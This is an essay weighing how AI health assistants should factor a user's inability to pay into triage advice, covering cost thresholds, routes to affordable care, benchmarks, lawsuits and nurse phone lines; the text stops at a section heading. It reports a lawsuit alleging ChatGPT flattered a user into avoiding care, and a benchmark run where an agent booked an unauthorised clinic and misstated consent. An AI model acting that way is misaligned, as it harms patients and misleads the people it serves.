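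Supporters of counting cost can point out that these patients cared about it. But a $100 charge affected the patients' choices far more than a tenfold change in medical risk did, which suggests that someone short of money may stay home whether her risk is 1% or 10%. Patients with incomes below $25,000 generally declined the chest pain test even when it was free, so price was probably not their only concern. Parents deciding about a child's head injury chose the test about as often when it cost $100 as when it was free, though only 125 parents took part. A user's cost ratio may therefore depend on whether she is asking for herself or for her child.

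A good explanation of the risk can help patients decide. *The Fast and the Furious*, a review of rapid tests for chest pain, describes a randomised trial in which some patients saw a picture of their own risk and discussed the options with a clinician. They knew more than patients who received usual care, felt less torn about the decision and were 19 percentage points less likely to choose admission for further testing. An ordinary conversation does not always convey the risk. Cardiovascular Business reports a survey of 425 pairs of emergency patients and physicians. Even after they had talked, only 36% of pairs agreed to within 10% on the patient's risk of a heart attack.

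All these patients were already in an emergency department, where a clinician could examine them and estimate the risk. The woman at home would be relying on the assistant's estimate, and Yamin and colleagues found that most models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning their stated percentages did not match how often emergencies occurred. The models were good at ranking patients by risk, which is enough for a hospital that can adjust the threshold using its own reviewed cases. A user who is told "12%" cannot make that adjustment. If the woman's true risk is 20%, the assistant has told her to stay home even though her risk is above the higher threshold.

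### When a missed emergency costs her more as well

The worked example changes only one of the two losses, but lack of money can also make a missed emergency worse, which lowers the threshold again.

An insured person who stays home and feels worse by evening can call her doctor or go in without thinking much about the price. The woman who cleans houses still faces the same bill she faced that morning, so she may delay again. If her appendix then ruptures, she could lose weeks of pay on top of owing a larger hospital bill.

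Some indirect evidence suggests that cost affects what happens after a patient goes home. Healio's *Insurance deductibles may impact ED visits for chest pain* (2021) reports on people who switched to insurance with a high deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes. In poorer neighbourhoods, the switch was associated with a 29% rise in hospital admissions for heart attack within 30 days of an emergency visit for unexplained chest pain. The absolute increase was small, at 0.6 admissions per 10,000 people per year, and the rise across all neighbourhoods was not statistically significant. The figures also count heart attacks without measuring how much worse each one was for someone short of money.

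The formula shows how large the second effect would have to be to offset the first. With the loss from an unneeded visit doubled to 2 units, people with a 12% risk should stay home only if the loss from a missed emergency is below about 14.7 units. That loss started at 10, so an increase of just under half means they should seek care again. If it doubles to 20, the ratio returns to 10 to 1 and the uninsured person has the same threshold as the insured one, about 9%. If it more than doubles, her threshold falls below that level, and an assistant that counts her lack of money on both sides should advise her to seek care at a lower risk than it would for someone with good insurance.

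## Third position: keep the urgency, change the route to care

If lack of money can either raise or lower the threshold for advising care, it may be better to keep the threshold the same and help with the bill. Supporters of the third position answer the medical question first, then treat the woman's debt as a practical problem to solve.

### The procedure

For an assistant, the position comes down to six steps:

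1. Judge the urgency from the symptoms before considering money, and ask any question whose answer could change the level.
2. State the level plainly, for example "someone should examine you today".
3. Ask what stands in the way. An old debt, a lost shift and the lack of a car call for different help.
4. Name the cheapest place that is adequate for that urgency, meaning one that is open in time and can do the examination.
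5. Say what help exists with the bill.
6. If the person still will not go, give a warning-sign plan: a list of named signs and a time limit that tell them when to seek care after all. Do not call the problem less urgent.

Judging urgency first keeps cost from influencing the medical judgment. But if the user's answer in step 3 reveals something that affects their health, such as rationing insulin, the assistant should go back to step 1.

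An assistant could easily skip step 3, because a user who mentions money seems to have explained the problem already. The woman with the stomach ache may be afraid of a second bill, or she may believe the hospital will turn her away until she pays the first one. In the second case, the assistant could remove the obstacle with a single sentence.

### Why questions can spare a visit

Asking more questions before referring someone can save them a bill without raising the threshold for referral, because the answers change the estimated risk. Suppose the assistant asks one good question of the same 1,000 people with a 12% risk of an emergency. In this invented example, 90% of those with an emergency answer yes, and so do 40% of the others.

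| Answer | Emergencies | Non-emergencies | Risk in this group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 108 | 352 | 23% |
| No | 12 | 528 | 2% |

With the 9% threshold for insured people, the assistant would have sent in all 1,000 without the question. With the question, it sends in 460, and 528 people avoid a visit they did not need. The 17% threshold for uninsured people gives the same result, since 23% is above both thresholds and 2% is below both. Without the question, the two groups would have received opposite advice. A good question therefore also reduces the disagreement with people who think the bill should affect the advice.

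Asking misses the 12 people who answer no but have an emergency anyway, so everyone who stays home needs to know which signs mean they should seek care. When no answer could bring the risk below the threshold, more questions only delay the person.

### A case at each urgency level

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) describes a user who got the worst headache of their life two hours ago. Their neck is stiff and light hurts their eyes. They have no insurance and don't want to go to the emergency room, so they ask what they can take. These symptoms suggest bleeding around the brain, and a cheaper alternative to a hospital would not be adequate. The assistant should skip further questions and say something like: "This could be bleeding around your brain, and nothing you can take at home will treat it. Call 911 or go to an emergency department now. They have to examine you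 even without insurance, and you can ask about help with the bill afterwards."

**Within 24 to 48 hours.** The woman with the stomach ache belongs here for the moment. The assistant should ask whether the pain has moved to her lower right side, whether it hurts to walk or cough, whether she keeps vomiting and whether she could be pregnant. Some answers would mean she needs emergency care. Otherwise, it could say: "Someone should examine your stomach by tomorrow morning, because early appendicitis can feel like this. A community health center can do that and may charge you less if your income is low. Call now and ask for a same-day visit. If they can't see you by tomorrow morning, go to an urgent care clinic or an emergency department."

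**Within weeks.** A 50-year-old man lost his insurance along with his job. A machine at the pharmacy has shown his blood pressure at about 150 over 95 on several days this month, and he feels well. The assistant can tell him, "You don't need an emergency department for this, but you should see someone in the next few weeks, because untreated high blood pressure can lead to a stroke. The usual tablets are cheap." He has time to apply for public insurance and collect proof of his income. The assistant should add that he should call 911 if he has chest pain, weakness on one side or trouble speaking.

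**Care at home.** A waiter has twisted his ankle and wants to know if he has to pay for an X-ray. Emergency doctors have a well-tested rule. If he can take four steps and has no tenderness when he presses on certain bones of the ankle and foot, he is very unlikely to have a fracture that needs treatment. The assistant can ask about both and, if his answers fit the rule, say: "You don't need an X-ray now. Rest it, raise it and wrap it. See someone if you can't put weight on it tomorrow or it isn't improving after a week." If the assistant only said "it's best to get it checked," he would pay for a visit he didn't need.

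### What the routes offer, and what they leave out

In the United States, the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) applies to any hospital emergency department that receives money from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, as most do. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services enforces the law and explains its requirements in *You have rights in an emergency room under EMTALA*. The department must offer everyone a screening exam. If the exam finds an emergency, the hospital must offer treatment until the patient is stable, or an appropriate transfer if it cannot stabilise them. Staff may ask about insurance at check-in as long as this does not delay the exam or treatment.

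The woman's old debt does not change this. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Consumer Guide* explains that hospitals must treat people in an emergency even if they already owe the hospital money. It also explains that the hospital can bill them afterwards, and that it has no duty to treat them once they are stable or once it has confirmed that they have no emergency. If the woman turns out to have indigestion, EMTALA entitles her to the examination, but she can still be billed for it. An assistant that tells her "they have to treat you" should also mention the bill, because that is what she is worried about.

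*Ch. 6. Patients as Payers*, from EMRA, an association of doctors training in emergency medicine, notes that the law's requirement does not cover outpatient clinics. A private urgent care clinic may therefore ask her to pay first.

Help with a hospital bill usually comes through charity care, where the hospital reduces or cancels the charge. Non-profit hospitals must have a written charity care policy in return for their tax exemption. According to the IRS's *Financial assistance policy and emergency medical care policy*, the policy must cover emergency and other medically necessary care, and the hospital must publicise it. The hospital cannot demand payment from emergency patients before treating them. But each hospital decides who qualifies, and some doctors at the hospital may fall outside the policy and bill separately.

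Patients can apply after treatment, and the IRS gives them at least 240 days from the first bill sent after they leave the hospital. For at least the first 120 of those days, the hospital may not sue over the bill, report the debt to a credit agency or take similar steps. The woman may therefore still have time to apply for help with her last emergency visit, so the assistant should ask when the first bill for it arrived. She will probably need pay stubs or tax forms to prove her income.

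For problems that can wait a day or more, community health centres are often the best route. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) funds about 1,400 centres with more than 16,600 sites and offers an online tool for finding one, according to its *About the Health Center Program*. The centres served about 32.7 million patients in 2025, 17% of them uninsured, according to KFF's *Community Health Center Patients, Financing, and Services*.

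The centres may not refuse anyone who is unable to pay, and they charge on a sliding scale. HRSA's *Chapter 9*, in the centres' rulebook, ties the scale to the federal poverty level, which is roughly $16,000 a year for a person living alone. Patients at or below that level pay nothing or a small nominal charge. Those with incomes up to twice that level get a partial discount, and those with higher incomes get none. In one example, a patient at 150% of the poverty level pays $40 of an $80 fee. A woman who cleans houses full time could earn too much for any discount, so the assistant should not promise her a free visit.

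Other routes suit narrower problems:

- A free nurse line can help someone who is unsure whether to go at all. Many of these lines serve only members of an insurance plan or patients of a health system, so an uninsured person may need to ask a local hospital or health department whether there is one she can use.
- Low-cost telehealth, usually a video visit for a flat fee, works for many rashes and prescription renewals. It is a poor choice for the stomach ache, because the clinician cannot press on her abdomen.
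- Drug programmes lower the price of treatment after a visit. Health centres can buy medicines at a discount under a federal scheme called 340B, some manufacturers help uninsured patients with expensive drugs such as insulin, and many older generic drugs cost only a few dollars a month.

Outside the United States, patients may have to pay before anyone examines them. Suppose a mother in a village in Oyo State, Nigeria, has a three-year-old with a fever who has just had a convulsion and is too drowsy to drink. The hospital is an hour away by motorcycle taxi, and she expects it to ask for a deposit before it admits him. He needs emergency care now, as he would anywhere, and the assistant should say so. It should then ask whether she lacks the fare, the deposit or both. If she lacks the fare, the nearest primary health centre may be able to start treatment and arrange transport. If she lacks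 only the deposit, she should set off while relatives try to raise it.

### When the person still will not go

Some people will still stay home. If the woman with the stomach ache says she will wait, the assistant could answer: "I still think someone should examine you by tomorrow morning. Until then, go to an emergency department straight away if the pain moves to your lower right side, hurts more when you walk or cough, or comes with a fever, repeated vomiting or fainting. Also go straight away if the pain suddenly eases and then spreads across your whole belly. If you still have pain in the morning, get examined even if you have had none of these signs. Ask someone to check on you tonight."

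She can notice every one of these signs without equipment. Sudden relief is on the list because a burst appendix can briefly feel like an improvement. The time limit is there in case the pain continues and none of the signs appear. The opening sentence repeats the original advice so that she does not think the plan means waiting is fine.

People who favour identical advice may object that a detailed plan for staying home can still sound to her like permission to stay there. Someone who would have gone in after a firm warning may settle for watching for the signs on the list, which is a good reason to offer the plan only after she has refused to go in. A plan also cannot make every delay safe. Someone with a possible brain bleed may lose consciousness before noticing any further sign, so the assistant should tell that user that there is no safe way to wait, and urge them to have someone stay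 with them who can call 911.

### The argument from follow-through

The main argument for changing the route is that advice protects only the people who act on it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100 people who cannot afford care each have a true emergency, and compare three kinds of advice.

| Advice | People who follow it | People who reach emergency care in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
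| Go to an emergency department | 50 | 50 |
| Go to an emergency department, with help on the bill | 75 | 75 |
| Go to a cheap clinic | 80 | 72 |

Plain advice is medically correct, but it gets the fewest people to the hospital in time. Adding help with the bill gets another 25 people there while keeping the advice just as urgent. More people go when the advice is to visit the clinic, but the clinic fails to send 8 of its 80 patients on to the hospital in time, so this option does slightly worse than help with the bill.

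The gap between 75 and 72 is small enough that other plausible numbers could reverse it. If help with the bill persuaded only 70 people to go to the hospital, the clinic route would get more people there. A supporter of the third position would then have to choose between that better result and the rule that the place must be adequate, which a clinic is not for a known emergency. The assistant could avoid this choice by offering the clinic only to people who have refused the hospital. If 10 of the 25 who refuse went to a clinic and it sent on 9 of them, the total reaching the hospital would rise from 75 to 84. The assistant has to wait for the refusal before mentioning the clinic, because someone who hears about both options at once may choose the cheaper one when they would otherwise have gone to the hospital.

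The table also leaves out people who only seem to have an emergency. When more people follow the advice to seek care, more of this group go to the hospital too, and charity care may not cover all of their bills.

To replace the invented numbers, researchers would have to measure how many people seek care after plain advice, how many more do so when the assistant explains the help available, how many reach a clinic, and how many of those the clinic refers onward in time. The three benchmarks below don't measure any of this because they grade what a model writes or does in a simulation and don't follow real patients.

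### Can assistants do this work?

The procedure fails if an assistant replaces practical help with sympathy. Ariel and Laban built a benchmark to test for this, with 230 scenarios in areas such as health, money and housing. They collected 4,134 replies from 18 models and scored them without knowing which model wrote each one. A scorer mentally deletes every purely comforting sentence and looks at what remains to judge whether reassurance has replaced substance.

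One example in their scoring guide is an uninsured person with newly diagnosed type 1 diabetes who is scared and does not know how to afford insulin. The sample reply, which is an illustration rather than a test result, is full of encouragement and adds that "there are programs out there". It gets 1 out of 3 for advancing the user's goal because it names no programme. A reply that offers nothing of substance beyond "talk to your doctor" also gets 1. In an emergency, however, sending the person to emergency care is the right answer and can earn full marks.

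Five of the 18 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, never substituted reassurance for substance in the 130 scenarios designed to provoke it. The worst, the small open model Llama 3 8B, did so in 37.7% of them. So empty sympathy is mostly a problem with older and smaller models, some of which are cheap to run and may still be in use.

A reply can score well here and still fall short of what the third position asks for. In the headache case, a reply that sends the user to hospital and ignores the missing insurance gets full marks. Ariel and Laban say that mentioning the hospital's duty to examine uninsured patients would make the reply "equally complete", while a supporter of the third position would call it better. They also say that the displacement score does not show whether the advice is correct, so a reply that names a clinic which closed last year could still do well.

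Finding the right place is harder. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,971 real services from a public directory in Indiana, covering health care, food, housing and other needs. The model being tested talked with another model playing a person seeking help. It had to ask for hidden details, such as the person's location, free hours and available documents, then search the directory and choose the one service that matched each need. Seven models each had 240 such conversations. For four of them, the table shows the share of conversations in which the model chose exactly the right services.

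| Model | All conversations | First choice available | First choice unavailable | User contradicts themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 67.5% | 82.5% | 52.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 72.5% | 55.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61.7% | 85.0% | 38.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.4% | 60.8% | 30.0% | 22.9% |

When no service fitted the user's first preference, the model had to ask what they could change, such as the day or the town, and search again. Every model did much worse on these conversations. People short of money probably face this often, because the nearest clinic may have no appointment or may require a document they don't have. The scoring is strict, since only one answer counts as correct, though several might suit a real person. Newer models are now available and may do better.

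*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) has the longest tasks. It turns 47 real cases from a patient-advocacy service into simulations in which a model must contact insurers, clinics and suppliers to arrange care that a patient already needs. A run passes only if the model reaches every required outcome and follows the rules, such as getting the patient's consent before sharing records. Fourteen models tried each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. The models reached the required outcomes in 47% of runs and passed in 34%. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but passed in only 52.5%. In one run, it booked the patient into a wheelchair clinic he had never authorised and cited his consent for a different office.

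Vasudevan and colleagues then gave two models a verified route, a list of steps known to work. Gemini 3.7 Flash's pass rate rose from 29.8% of runs to 91.5%, and Muse Spark 1.2's rose from 44.0% to 97.2%. The models could follow a good plan but often failed to find one. If the same holds for simpler referrals, a developer would gain more from keeping an accurate list of local routes to care than from relying on the model to work them out.

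### Clinics that have closed or never existed

This position fails most seriously when the assistant gives wrong details about where to get care. If a clinic turns out to be closed, an insured person can drive somewhere else, but someone who borrowed the bus fare and gave up a morning's pay may go home. If she has appendicitis, she has also lost hours in which it could have been treated, and she may be less willing to follow the next piece of advice.

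None of the three benchmarks shows how often an assistant invents a clinic when a user asks for one. In HoosierHelp, the model can recommend only services that its search has returned, so it cannot invent one. The closest evidence comes from BABA-Bench, where some agents passed on appointment details before the clinic had confirmed them. Searching a directory does not fully solve the problem, because listings may be out of date, as Li and colleagues warn about their own data.

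The rules on who pays also change. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, can pay for care received up to three months before the month of application. From January 1, 2027, the limit drops to one month for adults who qualify under the programme's expansion and two months for most others, according to a summary from the American Medical Association. NC Medicaid's *Medicaid is Changing in 2026-27* already warns North Carolina applicants about the shorter period. An assistant that learned the old rule would tell a woman treated in January that she can wait until April to apply, and she could lose coverage for that treatment.

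Whether an assistant is right to tell an immigrant that any health centre will see them can depend on the state. KFF's *New Policy Bars Many Lawfully Present and Undocumented Immigrants* (2025) describes a July 2025 federal notice that restricted more health programmes, including health centres, by immigration status. CLASP's *Court Rulings Maintain Access to Critical Programs for Immigrant Families* reports that a court then blocked the change in 20 states and Washington, D.C.

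The safest approach is to separate facts that rarely change from those that often do. An assistant can say with confidence that an emergency department must examine her and that health centres charge by income. For a clinic's name, address and hours, it should rely on a current directory, say when it last checked, and tell her to call before she travels unless she needs emergency care. If it cannot search, it can still give her the health centre finder and 211, a free referral line whose staff look up local services. It can also suggest that she ask whether someone can see her by tomorrow morning, what the visit will cost at her income, and what papers to bring.

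## Fourth position: assistants should not stand in for care people cannot reach

The third position works only if the woman with the stomach ache can find an examination she can afford. If the health centre has no appointment and she won't risk another hospital bill, the assistant may be the only adviser she has. Critics object to that outcome even when the advice is good. They think a chatbot can support people who have access to care, but offering it in place of care gives poorer patients a cheaper kind of medicine.

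### The solidarity gap

Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues (2026) state this view most fully in *Solidarity or Segregation?*, a viewpoint article on ChatGPT Health in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. They define solidarity in health care as a commitment to share its costs and benefits, because anyone can fall ill. A "solidarity gap" is the difference between that ideal and the uneven support people get. Other people's premiums would help pay for the woman's examination if she were insured, but she isn't, so she pays for it alone.

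ChatGPT Health lets users connect their medical records and wellness apps to the chatbot. It changes how people interpret information about their health but, as Barnhart and colleagues point out, does not make insurance cheaper, create appointments or add staff to clinics. It can therefore make people's needs appear met when they are not.

They expect this to make rationing medicines seem legitimate. Someone who can't afford a prescription might ask what happens if they miss a dose, and ChatGPT might correctly answer that one missed dose carries little immediate risk. The person may take this as permission to keep skipping doses, which can be fatal in diabetes. A more accurate model would not solve this, because the answer was already accurate.

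They expect something similar with self-medication, and cite a US survey in which 246 of 564 people (44%) had taken antibiotics without a prescription. The reasons included lack of insurance, lack of transport and the price of a visit. But the survey predates ChatGPT Health, so it also shows that people short of money treat themselves without a chatbot's help. To show that the tool causes harm, researchers would have to find people who rationed their medicine or treated themselves because of its answers. Barnhart and colleagues do not claim to have found any, and they list both effects as anticipated problems, not documented ones.

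Their point about uncorrected errors is less speculative. A person without a regular doctor has nobody to catch an assistant's mistake, so the same error rate can do more harm among poor people.

The political part of the argument is the hardest to test. Barnhart and colleagues fear a two-tier system in which some patients see clinicians who use AI and others have only a chatbot. Governments might then feel less pressure to pay for clinics, staff and insurance. So far this is a prediction, and access was already getting worse for other reasons. Extra federal insurance subsidies expired at the end of 2025, just before ChatGPT Health launched. The Urban Institute had estimated that this would leave 4.8 million more people uninsured in 2026.

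Barnhart and colleagues want universal access to care, mobile clinics in underserved areas, and possibly a levy on companies that own consumer health AI to help fund health services. They also want assistants to hand users over to human staff, and they would judge these products by whether fewer people go without care. They do not want assistants to turn the woman away to keep up the pressure for reform, which would harm her for the sake of a political strategy she never agreed to.

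They are stricter about triage, saying that people should not use ChatGPT Health for it at all until it reaches an established standard of accuracy. They do not say how accurate it would have to be, or whom someone with no other adviser should ask in the meantime.

### Why patients ask the chatbot first

Robert Shpiner, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, also sees chatbot use as a sign that care is hard to get, but draws a different conclusion. In "Why patients ask the chatbot first", a July 2026 commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine, he argued that warnings about chatbot errors are correct but do not explain why people ask. "The attraction is not that the tool is wise but that it is available," he wrote, as quoted in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026).

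Patient Care Online's commentary *Patient AI Use and the Decline of Physician Trust* also argues that patients' trust depends on practical matters such as how soon they can get an appointment or a reply to a message. People with good access to care can lose trust this way too. Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* (2026) describes Wendy Goldberg, a 79-year-old retired lawyer who asked her doctor how much protein she should eat. She received advice to stop smoking and avoid alcohol, though she neither smokes nor drinks.

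Shpiner told Patient Care Online that he would like medical practices to offer patients an assistant of their own. Staff would review the overnight questions, much as an emergency department nurse checks the previous day's discharges, and call back anyone who seemed to be in danger. This would add the human check that Barnhart and colleagues find missing. But it would reach only people who already belong to a practice, and the woman with the stomach ache may not belong to one.

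### "Better than nothing"

Defenders reply that critics are comparing assistants with care that many users will not get. Wachter says in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) that the advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's, though he does not regard AI as a replacement for a doctor. Laura Adams, a senior adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, similarly told Scientific American that assistants should be compared with the real alternative, which may be no care at all.

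Adam Rodman, a hospital physician who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, takes a narrower view. He told Riddle that a good time to use a language model is just before or just after seeing a doctor, when it can help patients prepare questions or understand what the doctor told them. He discourages people from using it to triage emergencies.

Rodman's advice is sensible for someone who has an appointment, and it could help a person who can afford only one visit to get more out of it. But it is least useful to people who have no visit to prepare for. It is also hard to follow, because the woman is asking to find out whether her stomach ache is an emergency. An assistant could apply his rule by telling people to seek care but never telling them that they can safely stay at home. That would prevent false reassurance, but it would also send many people to visits they did not need and would have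 to pay for.

### What the user would have done otherwise

Much of this disagreement is about what the user would have done without the assistant. The same assistant can help people who would have stayed at home and harm those who would have sought care.

In this invented example, an assistant recognises 80% of emergencies and tells people in the other 20% to stay at home. Of the people who would have stayed at home without its advice, a quarter seek care if it tells them to. Of those who would have sought care, half stay at home if it tells them to. The table compares two groups of 100 people, all with an emergency.

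| Group | Would have gone in anyway | Go in because of the assistant | Stay home because of the assistant | Net change in people who go in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly unable to pay | 20 | 16 | 2 | +14 |
| Mostly insured | 90 | 2 | 9 | −7 |

With these numbers, the assistant gets more people into care as long as fewer than two-thirds of them would have sought care without it. If it recognised only half of emergencies, as in the test of ChatGPT Health, that limit would fall to one-third. An assistant can therefore be better than nothing for people who cannot pay but not for the average user, depending on how often it misses an emergency.

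In the table, each person's alternative is fixed, which favours the assistant. The woman might stay at home this morning and change her mind at midnight if the pain gets worse. If the assistant has told her the pain is harmless, she may wait until the next day. Barnhart and colleagues also consider a longer period. They ask what care would be available in a few years if people came to rely on the tool, while Wachter asks what one person would do tonight without it, so both could be right.

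Researchers have little evidence on either question. Hutnyan writes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* (2026) that we know "next to nothing" about patients who use general chatbots for their own care. The surveys of people who turn to AI because they cannot afford care do not show what those people would have done without AI.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a randomised experiment in which Andrew Bean of Oxford University and colleagues gave members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to consult a chatbot. Riddle reports that participants identified the condition about a third of the time and chose the right next step, such as going to an emergency department, 43% of the time. They did no better than a comparison group who used their usual sources, such as a search engine.

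That result weakens the claim that a chatbot is better than what people would find for themselves. It is weaker evidence about people who would otherwise do nothing, and the participants were acting out a case and did not have to worry about a bill. OpenAI told Riddle that the experiment used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since dealt with some of the problems.

### The lawsuits

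The best-known lawsuit over ChatGPT's medical advice concerns a man who could have sought help elsewhere. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. The following account gives his side of the case, from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and no court has ruled on it.

Winters had used ChatGPT, then running on the GPT-4o model, since June 2024. He says it at first told him to consult a doctor, but did so less often as he asked more about his own health. In June 2025 he had several dizzy spells, one of which forced him to stop mid-sermon. He alleges that ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in a recliner. When he could not stand up and sent a photograph from the floor, it explained how to get back to the chair. When he wrote that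 people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

On July 13 Winters nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. Hours earlier, he says, ChatGPT had told him that tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous. According to the complaint, his doctors concluded that the clots had developed because he moved so little, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

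Winters does not claim that cost or a lack of insurance kept him from care. He had seen several doctors since 2022 and felt that they dismissed his symptoms. Emergency medical staff examined him after the sermon, his wife is a registered nurse, and people around him urged him to see a doctor. If his account is right, ChatGPT drew him away from care he could have had. He belongs with the people in the second row of the table, and his case is weak evidence about people who had no other care available.

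He asks the court to make OpenAI build in refusals to answer questions about diagnosis and treatment, end conversations automatically when a user needs immediate medical help, and suspend its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. A refusal might have sent Winters back to a doctor, but the woman with the stomach ache might search the web instead. Ending a conversation in an emergency would be safe only if the last message told the user where to go.

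The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes the case as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida had already made a similar allegation in June, in a broader suit accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe. Tanatarova's *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (2026) reports that in October the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who had tapered off her medication, sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice. The last two reports do not mention cost as a factor.

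### What OpenAI says its health products are for

OpenAI responded to Winters that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web. The company also says ChatGPT Health should support medical care, not replace it. Yet it promotes its products for times and places where care is missing. A chapter of OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* is titled "Closing access gaps". The company counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from "hospital deserts", which it defines as places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. OpenAI's *Keeping patients first* describes a future with "reliable support for when clinicians are not immediately available".

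In its January paper, OpenAI concedes that AI alone will not reopen a closed hospital, but says ChatGPT can help people in such places understand information, prepare for care and work around gaps in services. One of its examples is Ayrin Santoso of San Francisco, whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision in one eye. The family attributed it to tiredness. ChatGPT warned that it could be a sign of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, and her mother went to hospital. OpenAI chose this story to promote its product, but it shows an assistant leading someone to care when her family saw no emergency.

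The same paper gives the critics some support, because none of its five sample policy proposals would extend insurance or lower a patient's bill. The proposals cover sharing medical data, building laboratories, training workers and clarifying two areas of medical device regulation.

OpenAI's rules for users may be stricter than its promotion suggests. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents Winters, the company revised its usage policies on October 29, 2025 to prohibit people from using ChatGPT to get personalised medical advice without involving a licensed professional. If this opponent's description is accurate, the rule would seem to exclude the woman with the stomach ache, because she cannot afford a licensed professional. Less than three months after that revision, OpenAI launched a product that answers health questions using the user's medical records.

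## How often nurse telephone lines send callers to too little or too much care

An AI assistant has to judge urgency without examining the person. Nurses have done this by telephone for decades, and researchers have published evaluations of telephone advice since at least 1989. Most of that research comes from countries where a visit costs the caller little or nothing, so it is a better guide to how well people can judge urgency by telephone than to how many unneeded referrals are acceptable when the caller has to pay.

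### What happens on a call

If the woman with the stomach ache lived in Denver, she could call Denver Health's *NurseLine*, which is open day and night to its own patients and to city residents without insurance. The Mayo Clinic line described in *Telephone triage utilization among patients with limited English proficiency* serves existing patients of its primary care practices.

The nurse would work through the protocol for abdominal pain until the woman answered "yes" to a question. In a simplified version, the nurse might first ask whether she had fainted, then whether the pain was severe and constant, whether it had moved to her lower right side, whether she could be pregnant, and finally whether a mild ache had lasted more than a day. If she answered "no" to every question, the nurse would tell her how to look after herself at home and when to call back.

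*A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety of an Emergency* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels of urgency used on a Mayo Clinic telephone line that takes more than 400,000 calls a year. The most urgent level, "seek immediate care", covers everything from calling 911 to seeing a clinician within four hours. The lower levels are a visit within 12 to 24 hours, a visit within three days, and care at home.

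Nurses can override the protocol to recommend either more care or less. They might recommend less if the fainting happened last year, for example. Recommending less care is riskier, so it helps to have a doctor to ask. Nurses on the Mayo line can call an emergency physician for a second opinion between 7 a.m. and 1 a.m.

A nurse line's advice can also depend on what care is available, even when nobody mentions money. If the protocol calls for a visit within four hours and the clinic is about to close, the nurse has to either send the caller to an emergency department or let her wait longer.

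### Why one review reports both 97% and 46%

The most cited safety figures come from *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers, Smits and colleagues, 2011), a review of 34 studies of calls that nurses, doctors or other staff answered outside office hours. The review counted advice as unsafe if it underestimated the urgency in a way that could harm the patient.

| Callers | Studies | Average share of safe advice |
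| --- | --- | --- |
| All real callers | 10 | 97% |
| Real callers with highly urgent problems | 5 | 89% |
| Actors describing high-risk problems | 10 | 46% |

The first figure is high partly because most callers have nothing urgent, so it is hard to send them to too little care. If 50 of 1,000 callers have an emergency and the nurses miss half of them, only 25 calls are unsafe, and 97.5% of the line's advice still counts as safe.

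This doesn't explain the gap between 89% and 46%, since both figures concern urgent problems. Huibers and colleagues suggest the gap may come from how researchers judged the calls. The actors followed scripts with a correct answer fixed in advance, which made any mistake easy to spot. For real calls, experts often reviewed the decision afterwards, when several choices could seem reasonable and the problem might have turned out to be less serious than it sounded. The settings also differed, because six of the ten studies with actors tested emergency departments and urgent care services, which may not have had staff who specialised in telephone advice.

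Results also varied widely within each group. In the studies with actors, the share of calls that received safe advice ranged from 9% to 100%. One study of real urgent callers found 70% of calls unsafe, and leaving it out raises the average share of safe calls for that group from 89% to 93%.

In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008), actors rang 17 Dutch centres without revealing that they were actors, and the researchers compared the staff's questions and advice with standards agreed beforehand. A BMJ editorial, *Telephone triage in out of hours call centres*, reports that 58% of calls had an appropriate outcome and that staff underestimated the urgency in 41% of cases. It adds that general practitioners did little better than staff with less training.

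Huibers and colleagues see advantages in both designs. Actors present only a few cases, which may be unusually complex, while medical records can be less objective than a scripted call. The 97% is the least useful of the three figures for the woman with the stomach ache, because she needs to know how likely the nurse is to recognise appendicitis if she has it. The other two averages come closer to measuring that.

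The same distinction matters when comparing nurses with AI. The test in which ChatGPT Health under-referred about half of emergencies also used invented cases with answers fixed in advance, so the fairest comparison is with the 46%. That comparison is still rough, because the nurses had to ask about the symptoms while ChatGPT Health received them in writing, and many of the nurse studies are decades old.

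"Safe" in this review also says nothing about unneeded visits. A line that sent every caller to hospital would score 100%.

### What later reviews and trials add

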